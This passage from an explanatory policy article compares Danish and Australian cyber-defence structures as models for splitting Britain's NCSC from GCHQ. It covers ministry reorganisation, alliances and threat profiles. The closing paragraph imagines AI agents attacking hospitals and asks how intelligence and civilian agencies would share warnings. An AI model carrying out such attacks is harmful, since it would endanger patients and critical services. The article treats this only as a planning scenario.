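| The network security service, which runs the sensors | FE |
| Other operational cyber defence | FE |
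| Cyber work for the armed forces | FE |

Schack Pedersen's answer describes the division but not the reasons for it. The new ministry took over work from eight others to better coordinate emergency planning across government. The cyber move was therefore part of a much larger reorganisation and not simply a judgement on FE.

The two countries also moved less far apart than it appears from the dates, because Denmark took advice, standards and regulation out of its intelligence service but left the people who watch for attacks inside it. Britain might similarly move the NCSC's guidance and standards to the Cabinet Office and keep the analysts who trace intruders in GCHQ.

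### How far the comparison goes

Australia's experience gives some support to Hannigan's view that a shared building was not enough. Denmark's shows that a government can split a cyber centre and leave part of it in the intelligence service. Neither country provides a measure of whether companies recovered from attacks faster afterwards. Both also made other changes, as Australian companies faced reporting rules and Denmark was setting up a new ministry.

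Denmark has only about six million people, so dividing its specialists between two bodies may do more harm there than in Britain, which has nearly 70 million. But Britain might have more to lose in its alliances. Britain and Australia belong to the Five Eyes and Denmark does not, so British ministers can't judge from FE's experience how the Americans would react if part of the NCSC left GCHQ.

The two countries also face different threats. Denmark is a small NATO country close to Russia, while Australia is more concerned with China. A government may care more about having cyber advice and emergency planning in one ministry if it expects sabotage by a neighbour than if it mainly expects spying.

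The Danish split might work quite well if a hospital's AI system failed without being attacked. The new ministry could give technical advice and help with emergency planning without needing FE's secrets. An attack by AI agents would be harder to handle. FE's sensors might show the agents moving between hospitals, but FE would have to decide how much to tell the civilian agency before the agency could warn other hospitals. In Australia the same organisation could see the attack and send the warning, although it would still have to remove anything secret first.
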